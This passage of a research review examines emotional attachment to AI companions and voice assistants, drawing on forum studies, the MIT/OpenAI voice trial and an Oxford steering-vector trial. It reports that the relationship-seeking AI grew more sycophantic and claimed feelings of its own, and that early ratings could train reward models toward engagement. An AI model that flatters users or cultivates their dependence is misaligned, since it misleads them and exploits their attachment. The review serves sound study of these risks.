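Sad and angry posts about loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

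These percentages describe posts, and posts on a forum can become more negative because unhappy members write more than contented ones. De Freitas told the *Gazette* that Reddit users are probably heavier users than most, and that the research was based on language, not diagnoses. He suspects that the design of the apps and users' circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, both contribute.

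The updates removed a kind of conversation from Replika and a style of writing from ChatGPT, so the study shows that people can grieve for an AI's personality even when its voice hasn't changed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that Replika users predicted they would mourn their companion less than a pet but more than any other technology they were asked about, including a favourite voice assistant. A machine can evidently speak without inspiring much attachment. However, the participants were active Replika users, so they had already formed a bond with the companion they were comparing with other technologies.

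Other studies of lost companions also find grief, with some of the same weaknesses. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 changes on 19 platforms and found immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on the related Reddit forums. Changes that did more to cut off the relationship had worse effects. But unless a change removed the companion entirely, the study included it only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, so the sample leans toward changes that upset people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed a relational attachment to the model, and 13% expressed practical dependence, such as work routines built around it.

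The clearest case of attachment to a ChatGPT voice emerged after OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would retire Standard Voice Mode after 30 days and leave only the newer, more expressive mode. After protests, OpenAI reversed the decision on 9 September, saying that the old voice was "special to many". One user quoted by TechRadar was "devastated" about losing Cove, a preset voice they had listened to for over a year, and valued its restraint, calling it "calm, neutral, consistent".

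The voice can matter a great deal to people who describe ChatGPT as a partner. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for such relationships, found that voice changes came up in 9.13% of discussions, and members often treated them as a change in who their companion was. One member complained about the new pitch and tone, but also that the companion no longer seemed to know what their relationship was. Moving from Standard to Advanced Voice Mode changed both the sound and the model that chose the words, so even these users were reacting to both. Putting a new synthesiser on an unchanged text model would separate the two. It would also show whether users mind losing a warm voice or simply a familiar one. If they mind losing a familiar one, an update that made the assistant sound warmer could upset them too.

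## A four-week trial of neutral and engaging voices

In the randomised trial that accompanied the platform study, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. Users normally choose for themselves whether to talk or type. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who reported the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, have since given two accounts of the results. In the first, people who talked to ChatGPT ended the month less dependent on it than people who typed, after controlling for time spent using it. In the second, the assigned mode made no significant difference.

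### Three modes and three kinds of conversation

The researchers recruited adults online, gave each a new ChatGPT account, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They paid $100 to everyone who completed the study. Both voice groups used Advanced Voice Mode and differed only in the system prompt. According to Phang and colleagues, one prompt gave the assistant a more engaging personality than ChatGPT's default, and the other made it more professional and emotionally distant. The researchers switched off voice mode for the third group.

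The trial also randomly assigned people within each voice group to hear either Ember, a preset voice that resembles a man's, or Sol, which resembles a woman's. The neutral and engaging assistants therefore used the same two voices but differed in manner. Because a prompt created that manner, the trial provides evidence about how an expressive assistant affects people, but not about whether training with a reward would make an assistant expressive.

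The researchers paired each of the three modes with three kinds of conversation, making nine groups with an average of 109 people each. Some people received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on their most treasured memory. Others received a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked.

Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes:

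| Outcome | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Start of the trial |
| Socialising with real people | 0 to 5 | Start of the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

Emotional dependence is the closest of these to emotional reliance. It was not first measured until participants had used their assigned chatbot for a week. If an engaging voice made people more dependent in the first few days, that increase would be part of the starting score, and the analysis would subtract it.

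The modes also differed in how long people used them:

| Mode | Minutes per day | Compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 28% longer |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 42% longer |

Over 28 days, that comes to about two hours of text or nearly three hours with the engaging voice. The researchers estimated the time spent on text by rules of thumb, because a chat log doesn't record how long someone spent reading or thinking. The daily text average is below the five minutes participants were asked to complete, so either many people fell short or the estimate is too low. The comparison between the two voices doesn't depend on that estimate, and the engaging manner added about 11% to the time spent with the neutral voice.

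### Two accounts of the results

OpenAI and MIT jointly announced the findings on 21 March 2025, and the first full text of the paper is dated 25 March. In that version, Fang and colleagues compared people's final scores while holding constant their starting scores and daily minutes of use. Among people alike in everything else the analysis included, emotional dependence was an estimated 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text. On a nine-question scale from 1 to 5, a difference of 0.11 is equivalent to each person changing one answer by one step.

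The advantage faded as people used the chatbot more. A simple equation for such a pattern is

$$D = d_0 + cV + bT + eVT$$

where $D$ is dependence at the end, $V$ is 1 for voice and 0 for text, and $T$ is daily minutes. The difference between voice and text is then $c + eT$, which changes with time spent. If $c$ were −0.11 and $e$ were 0.01 (an invented value), voice would lose its advantage at 11 minutes a day and look worse than text beyond that. Few participants used the chatbot for that long. The average was 5.32 minutes, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the part of the line where voice looks harmful rests on a small number of people.

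The joint announcement by OpenAI and MIT presented this as a finding that voice modes were associated with better well-being "when used briefly" and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. It also reported that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

Fang and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The new abstract states, "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions", which covers the kinds of conversation as well as the modes. The revised paper still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

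The revised abstract does not explain what changed in the analysis, but the first version contains a clue. In that version, Fang and colleagues had already fitted a mixed-effects model, which uses the repeated questionnaires and allows for the fact that one person's answers resemble each other from week to week. The model showed no significant effect of voice, so the revised abstract now agrees with an analysis that was in the paper from the start.

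The other clue is in the regression that produced −0.07 and −0.11. Its table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom. That number should be slightly smaller than the number of independent observations, so with 981 people it should have been around 970. Fang and colleagues do not say that the software treated each person's five weekly rows as five different people, but if it did, and estimated nine quantities, the result would be exactly 4,896 (981 × 5 − 9).

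Such an error would barely change the coefficients but would make them look far more certain than they are. Copying every row five times adds no information, but it divides the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, by about $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2. A difference one standard error from zero, which chance produces about a third of the time, would then appear to be 2.2 standard errors from zero and count as statistically significant.

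A research repository at Stanford University still shows the original abstract of Fang and colleagues, and news reports from March 2025 predate the revision. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* has the subheading "Higher chatbot usage translates to higher loneliness, according to MIT." Both versions of the paper report a link between use and loneliness, but neither established that use causes loneliness, as "translates to" suggests.

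### Why holding time constant can mislead

Even with the right number of observations, the first analysis would have a problem because it holds time spent talking constant. Researchers often hold a variable constant to make groups comparable, but random assignment had already done that in this trial, and the voice could change how long people talked. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, comparing only people who talked for the same amount of time leaves that harm out.

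Suppose, with invented numbers, that each daily minute with a chatbot raises a person's dependence score by 0.05, and that a warm voice also soothes people, which lowers the score by 0.10. Suppose also that people type for four minutes a day but talk for eight because they enjoy the voice.

| Invented example | Minutes per day | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 1.20 |
| Voice, as people really use it | 8 | 1.30 |
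| Voice, if people stopped after four minutes | 4 | 1.10 |

Giving these people the voice raises their dependence by 0.10. If we hold time constant, we compare the first row with the third, and voice lowers dependence by 0.10. Both calculations are correct, but only the first describes what would happen if a developer switched everyone from text to voice.

In general, if voice adds $a$ minutes, each minute adds $b$ to dependence, and the voice has a direct effect $c$ at any given length of use, then

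$$\text{total effect} = c + ab$$

Holding time constant estimates $c$ and drops $ab$. In the example, $c$ is −0.10 and $ab$ is 4 × 0.05, or 0.20.

Holding time constant can even make a voice that has no effect on dependence appear to reduce it. In a second invented example, lonelier people use the assistant for longer and also become more dependent on it, while voice only adds two minutes a day to each person's use. The voice and text groups end up equally dependent on average. But someone who talks for eight minutes a day would have typed for only six, so they are less lonely than someone who types for eight. When the two are compared, the talker therefore scores lower on dependence, even though voice did not cause the difference.

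The trial's published figures fit this second pattern closely. If the modes did not differ in dependence overall, adjusting for time would give each voice a coefficient of about −$b$ times its extra minutes. Average use was 1.21 minutes longer with the neutral voice than with text, and 1.81 minutes longer with the engaging voice. If $b$ is 0.06, the results are −0.07 and −0.11, which match the published coefficients. This value of $b$ was chosen to fit, and two rounded numbers are weak evidence. A real soothing effect that was stronger for the engaging voice would produce the same pattern. But the adjustment alone is enough to explain the apparent benefit of voice.

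To separate the two routes, researchers would need to randomly assign the minutes of use as well as the mode. They could limit some people to five minutes a day, require twenty of others, and let a third group talk for as long as they wished. The first two groups would show how the voice affects people when length of use is fixed, and the third would show its total effect, including any harm from longer conversations.

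### Heavy use and worse outcomes

The finding that held in both versions was about people who used ChatGPT more than they had to. Phang and colleagues sorted participants into ten equal groups by total time, and the groups with the longest use socialised less by the end of the trial and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217. Its square is about 0.05, so time spent accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that change.

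Nobody assigned these people to long use, so something else may have caused both the long use and the worse outcomes. Less sociable people did use the chatbot slightly more, but the correlation between socialising at the start and time spent was only −0.09, too weak to explain the result. People who started with low scores also tended to improve a little over the month, perhaps because unusually low scores tend to drift back toward the average. Changes during the trial are harder to rule out. A participant whose partner moved out in the second week might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for scores at the start would not remove that effect.

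A longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found signs that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The direction of influence that a study finds may therefore depend on how researchers measure loneliness. The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks is stronger evidence that use itself can have an effect, because researchers chose at random who stopped.

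If long use does cause harm, an engaging voice could contribute by leading people to talk to it more, a route that the first analysis left out. Phang and colleagues found that the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. People in that condition also spent more of their conversations on small talk, and small talk made up a growing share of conversation as total use rose. People seem to enjoy this voice for its own sake. But the heaviest tenth was only 98 people spread over nine conditions, and overall outcomes did not differ significantly between the assigned modes.

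In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues also report that people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were more dependent on it and had more problematic use. This links trust and attachment, the two concerns about warm voices, but people may come to trust the chatbot because they have grown attached to it. The trial also can't show over-trust, since none of its four outcomes measures whether anyone believed a wrong answer.

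### What the null result can exclude

With about 327 people in each mode, the trial would usually have detected an average difference of a little over a fifth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of people's scores), or a smaller one after adjusting for their starting scores. It is therefore good evidence that a few minutes a day with an engaging voice does not make the average adult much more dependent within a month. It is weaker evidence that the voice has no effect at all. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole range of plausible values falls below it. The revised abstract does not report this range.

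As with the platform data, an average can hide rare cases. If an engaging voice raised dependence by two points in one person out of 50 and did nothing to the rest, the average would rise by 0.04, less than either of the disputed coefficients. A harm that affected one person in a thousand would probably not have appeared in this trial. Among ChatGPT's more than 400 million weekly users at the time, that rate would amount to more than 400,000 people.

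The trial was probably gentler than ordinary use by the people most at risk, since the researchers assigned the voices and most of the topics. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Dependence was low at the first measurement, so the trial offers little information about people who already rely on a chatbot. In the first analysis, the few who started with high dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. High scorers tend to score closer to average the second time, but that should have happened in both groups, so the difference is worth testing in a trial that deliberately recruits such people.

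Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 (39%) finished the trial. The nine groups ended at similar sizes, the smallest with 99 people, which suggests that people did not quit any one group far more often than the others. But some may have quit because they found the engaging voice irritating or the neutral voice dull, which would leave each group with the people its voice suited. Participants in the voice groups could also still type to ChatGPT, because the researchers could not turn text off. Any typing would make the groups more alike and an effect of voice harder to find.

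The two voices also differed in their wording. Phang and colleagues found that the engaging assistant triggered the classifiers for affective cues more often than the neutral one did. Participants' own messages showed no clear difference of this kind. Text replies triggered the assistant classifiers more often than either voice, perhaps because written replies are longer and contain more for a classifier to detect. The text group therefore read more affectionate wording than the voice groups heard, which could have masked an effect of sound.

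Participants as a whole finished the month less lonely and socialising less, but the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change because every group used it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a smaller trial that included a group without a chatbot. It had 183 people either chat by text with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. Those who attributed more human traits to it reported that it affected their relationships more. This fits the idea that anthropomorphism plays a part, although the trial did not assign people to see the chatbot as more or less human. Because the chatbot used only text, the trial also did not test what three weeks with a warm voice would do compared with none. A later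 and larger British trial varied how actively the AI sought a relationship with the user, which the MIT and OpenAI prompts had left loosely defined.

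## A month-long trial of AI that seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a bond with its users. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They recruited 2,028 British adults to chat with an AI every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions, ranging from cold and formal to openly friendly. People with the friendlier versions were sadder when the conversations ended, even though they enjoyed the friendly manner less as the month went on.

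### Setting the dose inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, and the next layer works from that list. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model is running. If $h$ stands for the activations at one layer and $v$ for the steering vector, the next layer receives

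$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much of the vector the researchers add. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 they add one full copy and the model becomes much more relationship-seeking, while at −1 they subtract one and the model becomes distant. The model's own parameters don't change.

To find a suitable vector, Kirk and colleagues used about 15,900 examples that language models had written. Each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. For any reply $r$, let $s(r)$ measure how much the vector changes its probability $p$:

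$$s(r) = \log \frac{p(r \mid h + d\,v)}{p(r \mid h)}$$

Here $d$ is randomly +1 or −1, so the vector is sometimes an addition and sometimes a subtraction. Training then looks for the $v$ that minimises

$$-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(d\,\beta\,[\,s(r_{\text{seek}}) - s(r_{\text{avoid}})\,]\big)$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the model may depart from its usual behaviour. Adding a good vector makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other reply less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse. The team trained 32 candidates and chose one for Llama-3.1-70B, an open text model from Meta.

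Steering also prevents users from changing the assistant's manner, which they can often do when the manner comes from a prompt. When simulated users made requests such as "act more like a tool" partway through a conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score changed by less than 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for models with prompted personalities dropped by about four points. The neutral and engaging voices in the MIT and OpenAI trial came from prompts, so some participants may have changed the assistant's assigned manner by asking it to act differently.

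The vector gave the relationship-seeking replies more humour and personality, but it also added simulated emotions and claims of lived experience. The trial therefore cannot show whether people respond to warm wording alone or to an AI that claims to have feelings.

The friendlier versions were also more sycophantic. In a separate test, which used a wider range of multipliers than the trial, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. This agrees with what Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to be warm. Some participants may therefore have enjoyed, and later missed, being agreed with. Most other abilities stayed within 2 to 5% of their usual level at the multipliers used in the trial.

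### Who took part

The team first had 297 people rate conversations at different multipliers. Their ratings of how warm, personal and human-like the AI seemed rose steadily as the multiplier increased, and the AI remained coherent.

In the main trial, participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes a day. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five multipliers: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They also randomized whether each person discussed personal and emotional topics or British political issues, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten participants finished the month, compared with 39% of those who enrolled in the voice trial, so dropouts are much less likely to have distorted the results.

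Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later. They came from the same pool, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or twenty, so comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than comparisons between doses.

For most results, the team compared the average of the two positive doses with the average of the two negative ones, so the baseline is a deliberately cold AI rather than an ordinary assistant. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking had risen over time, and the median 2025 model matched a multiplier of about 0.28. Because a typical assistant already has a positive multiplier, making it friendlier would probably have a smaller effect than the trial's headline figures.

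### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave each cigarette while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by asking once a week how much participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

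| Rating, 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |

These are averages over the month, and they hide a change in liking. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, the gap was about four points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, the gap therefore shrank by

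$$19 \times (0.17 + 0.19) \approx 6.8$$

The friendly AI lost much of its early advantage over the cold one. Slightly more than half of this change came from people liking the cold AI more as they used it. The friendly AI fell only about three points out of 100, so it would be an exaggeration to say that people grew tired of it.

Sadness, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and it rose faster the more relationship-seeking the AI was. Most of the increase came in the last week, when the statement about conversations being "finished this week" meant something different because participants were about to lose the AI altogether. The result may therefore reflect a reaction to losing the AI more than a bond that grew steadily over the month. The difference between versions is still informative, since everyone faced the same ending.

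Kirk and colleagues found no sign that closeness grew as excitement faded, as it can in a healthy friendship. The feeling of being connected and understood fell by 1.70 points a week in every group. It fell faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although it remained higher with them on average.

Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, because someone can be sorry that a holiday is over without feeling driven to book another. Two other measures come closer. One was a choice at the end of the study, when the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After a month of use, 43.9% said goodbye, compared with 28.0% after a single session. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who didn't.

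But the goodbye rate did not differ significantly between the friendly and cold versions overall. It was highest for moderately relationship-seeking AI and also high for the coldest version, perhaps because people were curious how it would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. Their choice to say goodbye shows that a month of daily conversation can make a farewell seem worthwhile, but it is only weak evidence that relationship-seeking was the reason.

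The other measure was how likely people thought they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future. Participants who had used the friendlier versions for a month rated this 5.83 points more likely than those who had used the colder versions, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. A single session made no difference a month later. The month-long result is the trial's best evidence that relationship-seeking AI creates demand for AI companionship and support, but it reflects what participants intended to do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

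### When the two came apart in one person

Kirk and colleagues estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed and sorted participants into four groups, because averages can't show whether liking fell and wanting rose in the same people.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 44.8% |
| Falling | Falling | 19.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 12.7% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.4% |

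They treat the last combination as a sign that dependency may be forming. But if liking and wanting were unrelated, and each was as likely to rise as to fall, a quarter of people would land in that group by chance, slightly more than the 23.4% who did. The sorting also depends only on direction, so a tiny drop in one and a tiny rise in the other would be enough to put someone there.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 20 people who used relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, one more came to want the AI more while liking it less, a difference of about five percentage points. The difference was one in 12 when people who discussed emotional topics with relationship-seeking AI were compared with those who discussed politics with relationship-avoiding AI. These results suggest that an AI's manner can produce this pattern in some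 people, but they do not show that one user in 20 becomes clinically dependent.

### Why a moderate dose had the strongest effect

More relationship-seeking did not always mean a stronger response. Liking, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at moderate doses. Kirk and colleagues described this with a curve of the form

$$f(\lambda) = b_1\lambda + b_2\lambda^2 + b_3\lambda^3$$

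in which $b_1$ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative. Near zero the first term dominates, so a little more friendliness raises the score. At higher doses the negative terms catch up. With invented coefficients of 6, −3 and −3, the scores relative to the unsteered model would be as follows.

| Multiplier | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the invented example | −6.0 | −3.4 | 0 | +1.9 | 0 |

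Here the two friendly versions average about 5.6 points more than the two cold ones, close to the real gap in sadness. But nearly all of that difference comes from the cold versions' low scores, and the friendliest version does no better than the unsteered model. Comparing averages can therefore overstate the effect of making an ordinary assistant friendlier. The trial also tested only five doses, which is too few to locate the peak exactly.

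The shape of the curve matters for safety because the versions people liked most in this trial were also, broadly, the ones they became most attached to. A developer who adjusted an assistant's manner until users liked it best would avoid the gushing extreme that might put users off, but would stop close to the dose that produces the most attachment.

### Mood, health and beliefs about consciousness

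People's mood was slightly more positive after talking to the relationship-seeking AI than to the colder versions, by 2.89 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. Relationship-seeking also had no apparent effect on longer-term emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues measured these with two scores that combined standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.05 on social health.

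The plausible range for the effect on emotional health was −0.10 to 0.06, and for social health it was −0.04 to 0.13. These ranges are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm within a month, at least from ten minutes a day, but a few people could still have been seriously harmed. Both effects are for a friendly AI compared with a cold one, not with having no AI.

People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, however, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a month of confiding in an AI may have kept people from a benefit they could have gained in another way, without directly harming them. Emotional topics also raised reliance by 8.61 points, about three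 times as much as the AI's manner did, and this gap grew over the four weeks. The topic may therefore matter more than the AI's warmth for some kinds of reliance.

The trial changed what people believed about AI as well as how they felt about it. Participants placed the relationship-seeking versions 14.48 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They also rated AI systems in general as seeming 11.01 points more conscious, and their belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings was 4.93 points stronger. Most remained sceptical, and a single session had no such effect on beliefs.

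This goes beyond the automatic politeness that Nass and colleagues observed, because participants' beliefs changed. But the AI had often talked as if it had experiences of its own, and hearing an assistant describe its feelings every day gives people a reason, though a poor one, to think it has some. A warm voice that makes no such statements may not change beliefs in the same way.

Some users seem to have been more prone to attachment than others, whichever version of the AI they had. People who already used AI heavily reported 11.4 points more sadness at parting than people who had rarely or never used it, a difference nearly twice as large as the effect of the AI's manner. Those with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging but had a stronger desire for AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests for groups that were especially sensitive to a friendly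 AI discussing emotional topics, and no result remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

### What early ratings would teach a reward model

Developers often collect human preferences from short first conversations with a model. In this trial, such ratings would have favoured the relationship-seeking AI by 11 points on engagement, when the lasting preference was about four. Kirk and colleagues conclude that these short-term preferences systematically overstate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking behaviour. Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour, so an error of this size could matter a great deal.

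Waiting a month before asking for ratings would correct the exaggeration but would not measure attachment. Even after twenty sessions, people found the friendlier AI more engaging and were sadder to lose it, so a reward based on those later ratings would still favour it.

The question participants are asked matters as much as the timing. They found the two kinds of AI equally helpful from the start, and their ratings stayed stable. Rewarding helpfulness in training would therefore have favoured neither kind, while rewarding engagement would have favoured the relationship-seeking AI from the first day. The size of the bias could be quite different in a real training run, because raters often compare two replies side by side, whereas most participants in this trial used only one version.

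All of this concerns written language. The nearest equivalent in speech would be a cascaded voice system with a steered text model. Steering would change its words in the same way but leave its synthesiser unchanged. Researchers could extend the trial with four groups, giving both the friendly and the cold text to a warm voice and a flat one. This would show how much of the sadness at parting comes from the words, how much from the sound, and whether a warm voice strengthens the effect of friendly words. Without such a test, it is unclear whether people would get used to a warm voice as quickly as to repeated expressions of affection, or whether a pleasant sound would keep its appeal longer.

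### Whether these bonds count as attachment

Kirk and colleagues call several of their measures markers of attachment, but psychologists often use "attachment" more strictly. Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a stable attachment has four functions in the classic theory. The trial covered these functions unevenly.

| Function of an attachment | Closest measure in the trial |
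|---|---|
| Wanting to stay close | Wishing to talk between sessions, and planning to seek AI companionship |
| Turning to the other for comfort in distress | None, because researchers set the schedule and the kind of topic |
| Using the other as a secure base for exploring the world | None |
| Distress at separation | One weekly statement about sadness, and the choice to say goodbye |

A person could agree with the statement about sadness because they had enjoyed the routine of the study or because the payments were ending. Average scores on the attachment measures other than self-disclosure were between 42 and 50 out of 100, so the typical participant did not quite agree with the statements. These scores look more like mild fondness than the distress of losing someone important.

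Dolan was reporting on a critical review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who examined 12 studies of social robots and chatbots. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. This does not rule out attachment or addiction in some users. In their view, researchers often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for quite different experiences. The review was not exhaustive, and some records of its original search had been lost, so the team had to recheck the included studies.

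De Freitas takes the opposite view. He argues that attachment theory already offers the right framework for relationships with AI companions, according to the HBS AI Institute, a Harvard Business School group he is associated with. He too relies on four markers of attachment, so the two sides disagree mainly about what satisfies the definition. *Human-AI attachment* notes that the companion app Replika has evoked behaviour resembling attachment between people. The stricter researchers want evidence that a person seeks out the AI when upset, draws security from it and suffers when it is gone.

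Both views could be right about different people. Someone who chose a companion app and has confided in it for two years may show all four signs, while a paid volunteer with a month of short conversations may show only traces of one or two. The trial is useful because it assigned each volunteer an AI at random, but the same design makes full attachment unlikely to appear.

The standard for addiction is higher still. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reserves the word "dependence" for cases of impaired control or harm to a person's functioning. Participants in the trial followed a set timetable for pay, so the researchers could not observe anyone trying to stop and failing. The trial's "dependency" pattern of falling enjoyment and rising sadness could be an early warning, but it includes neither impaired control nor harm to functioning.

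Questionnaires can also miss this distinction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales for AI dependence may mix emotional and practical dependence, and that others cover closeness without measuring dependence. A programmer who would struggle to work without a chatbot and a user who loves one could get similar scores. Reactions to a real loss are also hard to classify. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' grief and anger after Replika removed erotic role play to withdrawal, but acknowledges that such reactions may not be a diagnosable condition.

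A person can be emotionally reliant on an AI without a clinical diagnosis. Kirk and colleagues found a modest increase in sadness when an AI sought a relationship. They found no average decline in social health, but their questionnaires measured loneliness and social ties and did not directly measure neglect of other people, such as spending fewer evenings with friends.

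## Experiments on whether warmth makes people accept wrong advice

The month-long trials measured attachment but did not test whether participants believed a wrong answer. Testing that requires an experiment in which people receive advice and then make a decision. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on self-diagnosis. It comes closest to isolating the effect of the voice, because people heard scripted advice in both an expressive voice and a machine-like one.

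### The same diagnosis in two voices

Participants read a description of a patient's symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. An AI voice then either confirmed or contradicted their choice, and they chose and rated again. Each of the 81 participants worked through eight cases, four with each voice, which gave 648 trials. The voice contradicted them in half of these.

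The researchers wrote two or three sentences of advice in German for every possible diagnosis and had speech synthesisers read them out. They gave the expressive voice a lively delivery, with audible breaths and fillers such as "ähm". They made the machine-like voice sound flat by lowering the pitch and slowing the pace slightly. Both voices were equally loud.

| | AI confirmed the choice | AI contradicted the choice |
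|---|---|---|
| Participant changed the diagnosis | 1.2% of trials | 45.7% of trials |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The choice of voice had no detectable effect on any of these results, although participants rated the expressive voice as warmer, more pleasant, more human-like and more trustworthy than the machine-like one. They rated the two as equally competent.

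The null result for confidence is fairly strong. Confidence differed by about one point on the seven-point scale between confirming and contradicting advice, and this gap differed between the two voices by at most about a third of a point. The result for changed diagnoses is much less certain. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compared the effect of contradiction between the voices as a ratio of odds, with a plausible range of 0.34 to 38.99. Much of this uncertainty comes from the confirming trials, where people changed their diagnosis only four times in 324.

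The trials in which the voice disagreed with the participant are more informative on their own. The published coefficients imply that a typical participant changed about 45% of diagnoses when the expressive voice disagreed and 42% when the machine-like voice did. With 162 such trials for each voice, the margin of error on that difference is roughly ±11 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that the content of the advice mattered far more than the voice, but it doesn't rule out that a warm voice makes people give way in one extra case in ten.

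The study used a convenience sample. Sixteen people joined at a live event in return for a slice of pizza, the rest came through the researchers' personal networks, and 85% of participants were under 35. They heard only four short recommendations from each voice. They also judged both voices fairly artificial, so a lifelike voice might have more influence. Listeners use hesitations to judge how sure a speaker is, so fillers such as "ähm" could have cancelled out some of the benefit of sounding warm.

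The experiment also cannot show over-trust, because the researchers did not decide which diagnoses were correct. They are not doctors and had not had the cases medically checked. A participant who changed their mind may have been persuaded to correct a mistake or to make one.

### Friendly wording and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied warmth in a text chatbot's wording rather than in a voice. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, but chatbots sometimes answer Asian elephants. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and for every participant it was right three times and wrong three times.

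The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a neutral or a warm chatbot. They rewrote the neutral answers to make the warm ones, adding emotional words, emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could check anything online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

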